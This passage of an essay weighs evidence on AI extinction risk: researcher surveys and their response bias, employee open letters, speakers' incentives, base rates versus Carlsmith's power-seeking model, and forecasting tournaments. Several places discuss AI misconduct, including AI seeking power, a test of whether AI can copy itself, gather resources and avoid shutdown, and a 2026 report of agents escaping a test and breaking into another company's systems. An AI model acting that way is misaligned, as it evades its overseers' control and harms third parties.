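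But people can know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, a claim close to instrumental convergence. More than three-quarters thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so many of them must have reached that view without knowing much of the vocabulary.

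The link between familiarity and concern was also modest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Learning about the risk may make people worried, or worried people may be more likely to learn about it. People who know the vocabulary of astrology are probably more likely than average to believe in it, but that isn't evidence for astrology. A sceptic could also make the reverse of Field's argument, because the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with the technical concepts of machine learning.

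Selection into the field could explain a good part of the pattern. Among respondents who knew about scalable oversight (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought we could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 26 people knew the concept, and up to ten of them may have been safety researchers, who overwhelmingly rejected the statement. Leaving out ten people who rejected it would raise the 15% to about 25%.

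Field also tested whether reading about the risk changes researchers' minds. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, including one by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. This is only weak evidence against the view that knowledge produces concern, because five minutes of reading doesn't provide much knowledge, and only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

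Both explanations can be true, even of one person. Bengio's reading helped to alarm him, and his alarm led him to read more.

### Who answers a survey

Most researchers invited to either of the two largest surveys did not respond. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 authors and report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts the 7,595 people who started the survey. Of these, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses, about 4% of the number invited. AI Impacts compares this 4% with the 15% response rate for its own 2023 survey, but its 15% includes people who answered only some of the questions and excludes email addresses that didn't work. Finished surveys made up 13% of all invitations for AI Impacts and 5% for O'Donovan's team.

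A low response rate doesn't bias a survey if the people who answer have similar views to those who don't. O'Donovan's team assumes some self-selection but reports no test of how much. Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts made more effort to reduce and measure it. Their invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. In a pilot, they offered $50 to some researchers and nothing to others. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, and the team then offered payment to everyone. Payment reduces self-selection because it attracts people who have no strong feelings about the subject.

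AI Impacts also checked whether unworried people quit the survey at the extinction questions. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the question had been among the least worried, the median answer would still have been 5%. The median was also 5% among people who had thought little or very little about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. These checks are good evidence that a committed minority of worried researchers didn't produce the result alone.

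Public profiles can show the gender and education of people who didn't answer the survey, but not how likely they think an AI catastrophe is. AI Impacts looked up the backgrounds of many non-respondents and found, for example, that women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and that the women who did answer expected less extreme outcomes. But of two researchers with identical profiles, one might find the subject silly and delete the survey invitation for that reason.

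On the broadest question, 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. The true share would be 7% if none of the 85% who didn't respond would have said the same, and 92% if all of them would have, though neither extreme is believable. A more realistic possibility is that concerned researchers were twice as likely to respond as the others. In that case, the true share would be 31%, still nearly a third of the field. The vague invitation and the payment make a bias of that size seem unlikely, but the data don't rule it out.

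The other survey may have its own bias. O'Donovan's team studied researchers' views on responsibilities, a subject that could appeal most to people who care about the effects of today's AI. If it did, the 3% figure for those who named existential risk as their main worry would be too low for the whole field, but we can't tell without a test.

### Which arguments get found

Selection affects which arguments get made as well as which people get counted. A few writers and researchers have spent decades developing the case that AI could end humanity, but most people who find that case weak have no reason to spend even a year on it. If someone finds ten arguments for the danger and two against it, the difference may reflect how much effort people put into each side rather than the strength of the arguments, so counting them would be a mistake.

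Anyone can look up the counterarguments and judge them on their merits, whether or not somebody was paid to find them, but they may find them in a form given by someone who believes in the risk. To write the statements for his survey, Field picked out the most common objections from transcripts of 42 interviews in which AI experts responded to the standard arguments for existential risk. Those experts were answering on the spot, while the arguments put to them had been refined for years. Field then sorted the objections using a classification by Yampolskiy, who is almost certain that AI will destroy humanity.

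How much this matters depends on how hard the flaws are to find. Suppose the argument for catastrophe contains a subtle mistake, and each capable critic who studies it seriously has a 20% chance of finding it. The chance that nobody has found it is 51% after three critics (0.8³) and about 1% after twenty. An argument's survival is strong evidence only if many people have tried hard to refute it. Critics such as LeCun have attacked this one in public, and AI companies would benefit from a convincing refutation, but we can't infer from either fact how many people have looked carefully for a subtle mistake.

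### A thousand signatures

Open letters seem to avoid some of these problems, because named people commit themselves by signing. But a count of signatures means very little unless we know how many people could have signed.

O'Donovan and colleagues found 165,226 people who wrote AI-related papers that appeared online between January 2020 and February 2024. Suppose one in ten would be alarmed even if the danger were small, and four in ten if it were large. That makes about 16,500 alarmed researchers in the first case and 66,000 in the second. An organiser who wants 1,000 signatures has to persuade only about 6% of the alarmed researchers even if the danger is small. The organiser could therefore almost certainly get 1,000 signatures either way, so the letter's likelihood ratio is close to 1. An undecided person who put the chance of a large danger at 10% before seeing the letter should leave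 it at about 10%.

#### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* describes it as a request for the US government to help build tools to control the pace of AI development. akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) preserves a copy of the original list, which has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. They include chief scientists and safety researchers, but also recruiters and sales staff. The total later reached 1,324, according to Willison.

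The number of signatories is more impressive because they come from a much smaller population than all AI researchers. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes an estimate based on each company's headcount on LinkedIn that about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's had signed by the evening of the launch, or 4% of the three together. The Google figure is doubtful because the signatures came from several parts of Google, while the headcount of 10,219 seems to cover only its AI division.

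Even when we can estimate the total number of employees, the number of signatures doesn't show how many are alarmed, because we don't know what share of alarmed employees would sign. We can again assume that 10% of the estimated 26,259 employees are alarmed if the danger is small and 40% if it is large. If half of the alarmed employees sign, we should expect about 1,300 signatures in the first case and 5,300 in the second, so the 1,095 signatures from these companies would suggest that the danger is small. But if only a tenth sign, we should expect about 260 or 1,050, and the same 1,095 signatures would suggest that the danger is large. Alarmed employees might not sign because they never heard about the letter, were busy, feared their manager's reaction or disliked the wording, so the true share could be anywhere from a tenth to a half.

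The differences between companies are just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's higher share could mean that worried people prefer to work there, that the organisers had more friends there, or that signing felt safer because the chief executive had signed. The signatories may also have influenced one another, so even an accurate count may not represent 1,134 independent judgements.

The letter's wording also made it easy to sign. It warns that AI could advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems", but it doesn't mention extinction, and it calls for the option to slow down later instead of a slowdown now. thezvi, who strongly supports the letter, considers the ambiguity deliberate and sensible, because it let people with different views of the danger sign the same text. Of two signatories from OpenAI, Leo Gao described a deadly race in which survival depends on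 a coordinated slowdown, while Dean Ball said he didn't know whether slowing down would be necessary. Soares, who wanted a much stronger statement, complained that the letter played down the danger. A stronger letter would probably have attracted fewer signatures, so the number of signatures is partly a result of the mild wording.

The headline of CNN's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented a request for the means to slow down as a call to slow down.

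Who signed can be stronger evidence than how many signed. If a company's chief scientist would have been very unlikely to sign unless the evidence worried him, his signature has a high likelihood ratio, however many others signed. For someone who has warned about AI for ten years, the ratio is close to 1, because we already knew what he thought.

### Speaking for or against one's own interest

People usually trust a warning more if the speaker could lose something by giving it, but the possible loss makes the warning stronger evidence only if it deters people with weak reasons more than people with strong ones. The source in the earlier examples had warning probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, a ratio of 3. If the source could be fired for warning, they will warn less often. If this halves both probabilities, to 0.3 and 0.1, the ratio is still 3. If the probabilities instead fall to 0.4 and 0.05,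 the ratio is 8, and a listener who started at 10% moves to 47% instead of 25%.

A motive to warn has the opposite effect. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an executive would warn for commercial reasons whether or not the claim is true, and that otherwise he behaves like the original source. He then warns with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false. His warning is only about 1.3 times as likely if the claim is true, so it raises the listener's probability for the claim from 10% to 13%.

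#### Employees who leave and employees who stay

People who resign in protest usually give up a good salary and may also take a legal risk. The Hill reported that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a public letter asking companies to allow criticism, and that six of them withheld their names. The signatories complained of broad confidentiality agreements and of companies' "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight." Thirteen signatures under those conditions may be better evidence than several hundred on a letter that the chief executive has also signed. Yet 267 of the original signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", or 24%, were anonymous, so some employees apparently still expected signing to harm them.

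Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic began the warnings of September 2026, had signed "Pacing the Frontier" in July. Resigning was a much greater sacrifice than signing. But the number of resignations also has to be judged against the number of employees. If one employee in 1,000 would resign in protest each year even when the danger was small, a company the size of Anthropic, with about 5,600 staff, would average five or six such resignations a year and almost never go a year without one. A single resignation is therefore weak evidence that the danger is large, though fifty in a year would be much stronger evidence. What a departing employee reveals may matter more than the departure. The 2024 letter pointed out that companies hold a great deal of information about their systems that outsiders can't see, and a new fact from inside a company is useful regardless of how many people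 resign.

Staying in an AI job is probably slight evidence that someone is less worried than they sound, though much weaker evidence than it would be if leaving could stop the work. Sceptics sometimes go further and argue that employees who stay can't really believe their own warnings. But someone who thinks rivals would build the same systems anyway could be frightened and still see no benefit in leaving, particularly if they work on safety. Staying is also comfortable and well paid, which gives people a reason to find this argument for staying convincing.

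#### Executives

A chief executive who warns about AI may also be advertising it. Saying that a company is close to automating AI research, and that the results could be hard to control, implies that its product is extraordinarily powerful. Warnings can also support rules that would hurt competitors. Willison describes how, a few days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, Anthropic responded to an open letter that supported models anyone can download. Amodei warned about the misuse of AI in cyberattacks and biological attacks, and called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). He may well be right about the dangers, but Anthropic sells access to its models and would benefit if rivals couldn't copy them.

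The commercial motive doesn't explain everything. Fortune (2026) found it striking that senior people from fiercely competing companies had signed the same statement, and a government with the power to slow AI down could cost all of them a lot of money. An executive can also sincerely want a slowdown while continuing to race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing on, whatever the others do, although all would prefer to stop together. A frightened executive in that position would ask the government to restrain everyone, but so would one who wanted to appear responsible without giving anything up, so the request alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

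Warnings are more convincing when they damage the speaker's business or when the speaker acts on them. A company that admits it has lost control of one of its own systems may impress some customers with the system's power, but it will frighten others and attract regulators. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had at least partly halted work to deal with such problems. Stopping work costs money, so it is better evidence of concern than signing a warning, though the concern may be about today's systems rather than extinction.

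#### Sceptics and safety organisations

Reassurances should be discounted in the same way. A company's researchers have an incentive to believe that their work is safe, and LeCun dismissed the danger in 2018 and 2023 while Meta was paying him. Scientists who have spent years telling people that the danger is imaginary, or that current methods will never lead to human-level AI, can also have a reputation to protect. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, almost no researchers in firms named environmental harm as their main worry about AI, compared with 2% of those in universities. The difference could reflect self-interest, or people with environmental worries may avoid those firms.

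Safety researchers would lose their funding and much of their purpose if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Grace and colleagues received money from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pay for work to reduce AI risk. AI Impacts replies that such money is easy to find, so there was little need to please anyone, and that it would be strange to pay respondents about $100,000 to reduce bias and then introduce bias to suit the funders. This reasonably answers the charge of deliberate distortion, but it doesn't address whether people who think AI is dangerous are more likely to design, fund and publicise surveys about the danger.

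A person's interests should affect how much we trust their word, but not how we judge an argument we can check ourselves. If LeCun gives a reason why intelligent machines wouldn't seek power, who pays him doesn't affect whether the reason is good.

### The certainty trough

Being close to a technology may affect how sure people are as well as what they believe. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who studied the accuracy of nuclear missiles, proposed that uncertainty follows a curve he called the certainty trough. The people who produce knowledge about a technology are quite uncertain, because they know about the awkward test results and the assumptions behind the calculations. People one step away, such as managers and users who are committed to the technology but depend on others' reports, are much less uncertain. People who are further away, or who distrust the institutions involved, are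 also quite uncertain.

If this applies to AI, we should expect an engineer who trains models to be less sure what those models will do than an investor who has read a summary. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from their survey that the researchers closest to AI are more uncertain about it, as the idea predicts, but most of their results compare what people think rather than how sure they are. Grace and colleagues provide better evidence that AI researchers are uncertain. In 2023, 68% of their respondents thought good outcomes from AI that outperforms humans at every task were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance. To test for a trough, someone would have to ask investors and managers the same questions.

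It also isn't obvious who is close to the question of catastrophe, since whether one happens depends on governments as well as machines. Some people close to the technology are very sure of themselves, including LeCun, who according to Field puts the probability of catastrophe at effectively zero. The curve implies that the public, at its far end, should be uncertain, but near-certainty of catastrophe seems more common among the public than among AI researchers.

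The trough is still a good reason not to treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, whether it comes from a salesman who promises AI is safe or a commentator certain that it will kill us. But uncertainty among the people who build AI is not reassuring, because an engineer who can't say whether the risk is 2% or 20% has given us no reason to think it is close to zero.

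## When base rates and detailed models give different answers

An engineer who can't say whether the risk is 2% or 20% could estimate it again with a method that relies on different knowledge. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the management scholar Dan Lovallo described two ways to forecast in their work on why plans go wrong. An inside view is a forecast based on a model of the particular case, while an outside view is based on how often similar cases turned out a certain way. The similar cases are the reference class, and the frequency of that outcome among them is the base rate.

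Suppose five teachers are writing a new school course. They list its units, allow a month for each, and expect to finish in 18 months. This estimate is an inside view. Then one of them remembers ten similar projects. Three teams gave up, and the other seven took between four and eight years. On the outside view, this team has a 30% chance of never finishing, and if it does finish, it will probably need at least four years. The plan could be right about every task it lists and still be much too short, because it leaves out unpredictable delays such as illnesses, quarrels and changes of head teacher. The outside view accounts for such delays because the earlier teams had them too.

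When an outside view is wrong, it is usually because it leaves out how the present case differs from past ones. If the earlier teams worked unpaid in the evenings and this one works full time, a forecast based on their record is too pessimistic.

Base rates and detailed models tend to fail in different ways, so agreement between them would be stronger evidence than agreement within either. Two teachers who check the same plan will probably forget the same delays. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, then by the effective number formula their two forecasts are equivalent to 2 / 1.8, or about 1.1, independent ones. If one forecast comes from the plan and the other from past projects, and the correlation is only 0.1, they are equivalent to 2 / 1.1, or about 1.8. Similarly, if a hundred researchers had all accepted the same flawed argument about AI, the flaw wouldn't explain why a historian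 reached the same figure only by counting how past dangers turned out.

### An inside view of AI risk

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith produced an unusually explicit inside view of AI risk for the period up to 2070. Hadshar, who analysed forecasts of AI risk with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists his first four estimates, each of which assumes that the ones before it came true:

- 65% that people will be able to build, at a reasonable cost, AI systems that can plan and act strategically
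- 80% that there will be strong incentives to build and use them
- 40% that it will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use
- 65% that some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that do enormous damage, for example more than $1 trillion

Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 = 0.135, or about 14%. Carlsmith's estimate for an existential catastrophe was lower, at 5%, because a trillion-dollar disaster could still leave humanity in control.

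The steps make it easy to see where someone disagrees, but the result is very sensitive to the estimate for each one. If each of the four estimates were a third lower, the product would be 2.7%. If each were 90%, it would be 66%. The errors also probably go in the same direction, because a person who is too gloomy about one step is likely to be too gloomy about the next. But the model covers only one route to disaster, so its result could be too low even if every estimate is right.

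### Which past cases resemble AI?

An outside view would be a useful check on a model like this, but its estimate depends on the reference class. One possible class is technologies that somebody warned would end humanity. Suppose there have been 50 of these. None ended humanity, but a record of 0 in 50 doesn't mean the chance for the next one is zero. A standard correction, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary case of each outcome, which gives 1 / 52, or about 2%.

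Another possible class is species that met a more capable species. Many large mammals died out after humans reached their continents. If 20 of 30 such species had died out, the same rule would give 21/32, or about 66%.

Neither reference class fits AI well. If an alarm about human extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it, so a perfect record of false alarms is less reassuring than it looks. But large mammals, unlike people developing AI, didn't design humans, test them or decide whether to release them, and some species, such as dogs and rats, have done very well alongside us.

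Giving the first class 90% of the weight and the second 10% produces a combined estimate of about 8%, most of it from the second class. Giving the second class 20% raises the estimate to about 15%. The choice of weights matters more than anything in either record, and we can't settle it from the records. We have to judge whether advanced AI will be more like a tool or more like a rival species, which is also one of the main questions in forming an inside view. The two methods are therefore much less independent for AI than they are for school courses.

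The figures of 50 and 30 are invented, and people who appeal to past alarms or extinct mammals have rarely made a list and counted either, so they are usually offering an analogy instead of a base rate. In *Taboo "Outside View"*, Kokotajlo (2021) objects that "outside view" has come to cover far too many methods. He says people in the effective altruism movement use it for analogies, extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting a known bias, and distrusting a claim because it sounds weird. He recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method actually used. He compiled his list from what he calls a fuzzy memory of hundreds of conversations, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's copy of the essay, so it can't show how common each use is.

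The confusion matters because evidence that one of these methods works isn't evidence that the others do. Counting past projects may predict how long the next one will take, but that success is no reason to dismiss AI risk for sounding like science fiction. The methods can also conflict, as when extending recent trends suggests that AI will keep improving quickly, while distrust of strange claims suggests that the danger is small. Counting the separate reasons for a conclusion therefore requires distinguishing the methods, though one could defend the broad meaning because none of them needs a model of how AI would cause a disaster.

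### Whether any method is good enough

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of AI risk, reject both kinds of forecast as a basis for policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published in AI as Normal Technology, they argue that no available method gives a usable probability. Nothing in history is similar enough to extinction by AI for forecasters to estimate the risk from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. There is also no theory of AI and the societies that use it comparable to the physics astronomers use to calculate the risk of an asteroid impact. That leaves personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor think that expressing it as a number makes speculation look like measurement, since nobody can test a forecaster's skill on events that are rare or have never happened.

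*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends probabilities because they make people accountable. If forecasters state numbers about AI progress, others can later see who was consistently right. This is a good reason to ask for forecasts about the next few years, but it helps less with extinction, because no one would survive to credit the forecasters who predicted it.

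Aryeh Englander, a reader of the newsletter then called AI Snake Oil, made a different objection. If the forecasts are too unreliable to justify restricting AI, they are also too unreliable to support the essay's claim that such restrictions are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. Englander was willing to accept that governments should choose policies that make sense across a range of estimates. Requiring companies to report serious accidents, for example, could be worthwhile whether the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%. A ban on larger models is harder to justify this way.

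A third response comes from the blog Planned Obsolescence, whose author is very worried about AI but has some sympathy for the essay. The blog compares science to a court, which excludes even informative rumours. Such rules make science slow. In 1896, Svante Arrhenius estimated how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, about eighty years before anything like a scientific consensus formed. The author still thinks relaxing the rules for policy in general would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than sensible AI laws.

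But we may not have eighty years with AI. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found in a trial that early 2025 tools seemed to make programmers slightly slower. Its attempt to study late 2025 tools failed because programmers dropped out or changed what they worked on to avoid doing their usual tasks without AI. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that nobody can measure the chance of extinction well enough to base a particular law on it. But an undecided person still has to believe something in the meantime, and can ask whether people who reason in different ways reach similar estimates.

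### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, is the largest attempt to find out whether base rates and detailed models agree. It compared superforecasters, who often rely on base rates, with specialists, who know more about the systems. This is only a rough test, because both groups used both methods. According to Hadshar, the teams' written arguments for a lower risk included the poor record of past forecasts about advanced AI, which is an outside view, and the difficulty of killing people in remote places, which comes from thinking through how an attack would work.

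*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explains why ordinary forecasting tournaments work poorly for this subject. Feedback on accuracy comes slowly, and early signs of distant outcomes are hard to find. The Institute couldn't wait until 2100 to pay the winners, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and also predicted those of other experts and superforecasters, and the people whose predictions were most accurate scored highest. Participants worked in teams through four stages, and the Institute gave prizes for good written explanations.

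The AI experts' median estimates were much higher than the superforecasters'. Extinction here includes the human population falling below 5,000, and catastrophe means more than 10% of humanity dying within five years.

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
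| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |

People often cite two higher figures, 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, as estimates of AI risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives them as median estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes, and the 6% comes from experts across all the fields the tournament covered.

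Four months of discussion barely changed anyone's mind. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that this would be puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence by Bayes' rule. They suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their views, particularly about distant dates, where they didn't risk the embarrassment of being proved wrong. In support, they report that participants who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

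The first finding is weak evidence of bias, because someone who fears systems that don't exist yet should give a much higher figure for 2100 than for 2030. The second is harder to dismiss, because it shows that the worried participants misjudged their colleagues, whatever the truth about AI. But people can misjudge their colleagues without misjudging AI, which also limits what reciprocal scoring can show. In both groups, people with higher reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. Among AI experts, the top fifth, which was only five people, had a median of 0.24% for extinction by 2100. Hadshar points out that superforecasters scored better because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. The two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so some may have scored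 well because they knew the other participants.

Selection could explain part of the gap between the groups. Readers commenting on the Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also noted that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The effective altruism movement has long treated AI as a leading danger, so the experts who stayed were probably more worried than AI experts in general.

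Temperament or general outlook may matter too. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and biological threats. Knowledge of AI can't easily explain this, because it is little help in estimating the chance of a pandemic. A low opinion of how well governments handle emergencies would explain all three high estimates.

The gap narrowed when the forecasters had to assume that advanced AI would arrive. After the tournament, the Institute asked for the chance of extinction if, by 2070, AI could cheaply replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% without this assumption to 1% with it. The AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%, so it went from about nine times the superforecasters' to six times. For extinction by 2200, with the same assumption,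 the superforecasters' median was 3% and the experts' was 7%, a little over twice as high. These comparisons include only about 20 experts, and the follow-up questions didn't define extinction, but they suggest that the groups disagreed partly about when AI would become powerful.

Both groups also gave AI the largest share when the Institute asked them how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among several risks.

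### Eight weeks of argument

Perhaps the tournament was a poor place to change people's minds. In *The Extinction Tournament* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants hadn't really encountered the arguments about AI before, and that a couple of months of discussion among a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. One participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback on a forecast and forgetting the details by the time it came.

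The Institute tested this explanation in April and May 2023 through an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because the participants came from the two ends of the debate, their medians don't represent forecasters or AI experts in general.

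Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They read, wrote and talked on video calls, and each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median went from 25% to 20%, but three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to the risk after the release of GPT-4. Lack of time and misunderstanding therefore seem unlikely to explain most of the disagreement.

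The odds at a probability of 25% are about 333 times the odds at 0.10%. Someone who started at 0.10% would need six independent warnings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, to get past 25%. This helps explain why a few good arguments didn't close the gap, especially since the sceptics doubted that arguments with many steps were much use for forecasting.

The participants also looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds, and preferred ones that would have an answer by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Many sceptics wanted a real demonstration of this kind before they would trust the theory. Several more years of progress without one would have reassured the concerned group. Yet the Institute expected the answer to close only 5% of the gap between the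 median pair of opponents, reducing it from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Even a fairly informative question may not move people far. Rosenberg and colleagues describe one for a person who puts the risk at 25%. There is a 20% chance that the answer will lower their estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it will raise it to 29.7%. The two results average out to the original 25%:

0.20 × 6.2% + 0.80 × 29.7% = 25%

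A person's possible increases and decreases in their estimate, weighted by how likely they think each is, have to balance out, because a person who expected the evidence to raise their estimate on average should have raised it already. The answer that would change their mind a lot is also the one they think unlikely.

In 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test and broken into another company's systems. This is closer to the demonstration the sceptics wanted than anything they had seen in 2023. But escaping once is easier than surviving outside the test, gathering resources and resisting shutdown.

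The two groups started from different reference classes. The sceptics tended to begin with the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants began with the mammals that disappeared after humans arrived. Each side had past cases that supported its model, so the disagreement wasn't simply between people who use base rates and people who use models. One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds, which suggests that the 22 forecasts were far from independent.

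### Agreement over a thousand years

The two groups agreed much more closely about the next thousand years. The median probability they gave to AI causing at least one of several severe harms in that period was 30% among the sceptics and 40% among the concerned group. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted the finding that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe.

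The question covered more than extinction. It also counted a halving of the human population because of AI with the wrong goals, and a fall in average human well-being to below 4 out of 10. Because the Institute extended the period and broadened the harm at the same time, we can't tell how much each change did to bring the groups together. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, the chance of one of these harms between 2023 and 2100 would be

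1 − 0.70^(77/1000) ≈ 2.7%

This is more than 20 times their 0.12% for an existential catastrophe by 2100. Both figures can be right if most of the harms they had in mind would come later or leave humanity able to recover. The concerned group expected much more of the risk to come before 2100.

The two groups largely agreed that powerful AI would arrive. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the concerned group's median estimate of the year AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics therefore seem to have expected people to stay in charge for centuries alongside machines that outperform them at most mental work. Some of them argued that AI would also need strong physical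 abilities to do severe damage, and that a long tail of tasks would still need humans. An undecided person who can judge this disagreement, which is more specific than whether AI is dangerous, has learned which side to trust more.

The agreement about the distant future shows that these sceptics were not dismissing the danger as science fiction. One of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". The agreement is much weaker support for urgent action, because someone who expects AI to take over in 2450 can reasonably hope that people will learn to control it first. The similarity between 30% and 40% also isn't strong evidence that either figure is accurate. Nobody has a track record of forecasting a thousand years ahead, and people who have no idea often choose a number near the middle.

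### From benchmarks to extinction

Events since 2022 have partly favoured the specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which AI experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. For the results on three language-model benchmarks, the experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, and the superforecasters 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%. The experts' probability for each of the four results was therefore about 2 to 4 times the superforecasters'. If the results were independent, multiplying these ratios would give about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI progress better. But all four results followed from the same unexpected improvement in language models, so the true combined ratio could be closer to 2 to 4.

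On the tournament's climate technology questions, specialists were less accurate than superforecasters. Specialists had expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters had expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Specialists' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air were also further off. These were different specialists from the AI experts, but if specialists generally expect fast progress in their own field, they would forecast well on AI and badly on climate technology. The AI experts' better forecasts may therefore be partly due to a general tendency that happened to suit AI.

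Both groups underestimated AI progress in 2022, so an outside view based on their record is a reason to expect powerful AI sooner than they did. It is much less clear how far this should raise anyone's estimate of extinction. In the adversarial collaboration, the median sceptic already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If the danger from such AI stayed the same, raising that to 100% would increase the sceptic's estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to about 0.13%. Nearly all the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do and how society would respond, which a mathematics test doesn't measure. Faster progress could still increase the danger by leaving less time to prepare and more time before 2100 for something to go wrong. It could also reduce the danger if AI systems became useful for safety research.

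The tournament's next questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people at most kinds of mental work) exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. A yes would favour the experts' forecasts by 9 to 1, while a no would favour the superforecasters' by only about 1.09 to 1, because both groups thought a no was likely. Neither answer would directly test whether such a system would be dangerous.

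## What is lost when people adopt each other's opinions

The superforecasters and AI experts in the 2022 tournament barely moved towards each other's estimates, although each group could have assumed that the other knew something it didn't. If they had moved, many of them might have become more accurate. But any agreement between the groups would then have been weaker evidence about AI risk, because part of it would have come from the groups adopting each other's opinions.

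People defer when they adopt another person's opinion, wholly or partly, because of who holds it. Deferring to better-informed people often makes a person's opinions more accurate, but when many people do it, their agreement gives a third party less evidence.

### Ten verdicts with the information of two

In 1992 the economist Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models in which sensible people come to agree by copying one another, which economists call an information cascade. Later people add no information when they copy earlier ones, so the group's agreement means very little.

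Suppose a new technology has a 50% chance of being dangerous, and ten people take turns saying whether it is. Each person has private evidence that points to the right answer 70% of the time. They hear the earlier verdicts but not the evidence behind them. Each person gives the more probable answer, or follows their own evidence if the two answers are equally probable.

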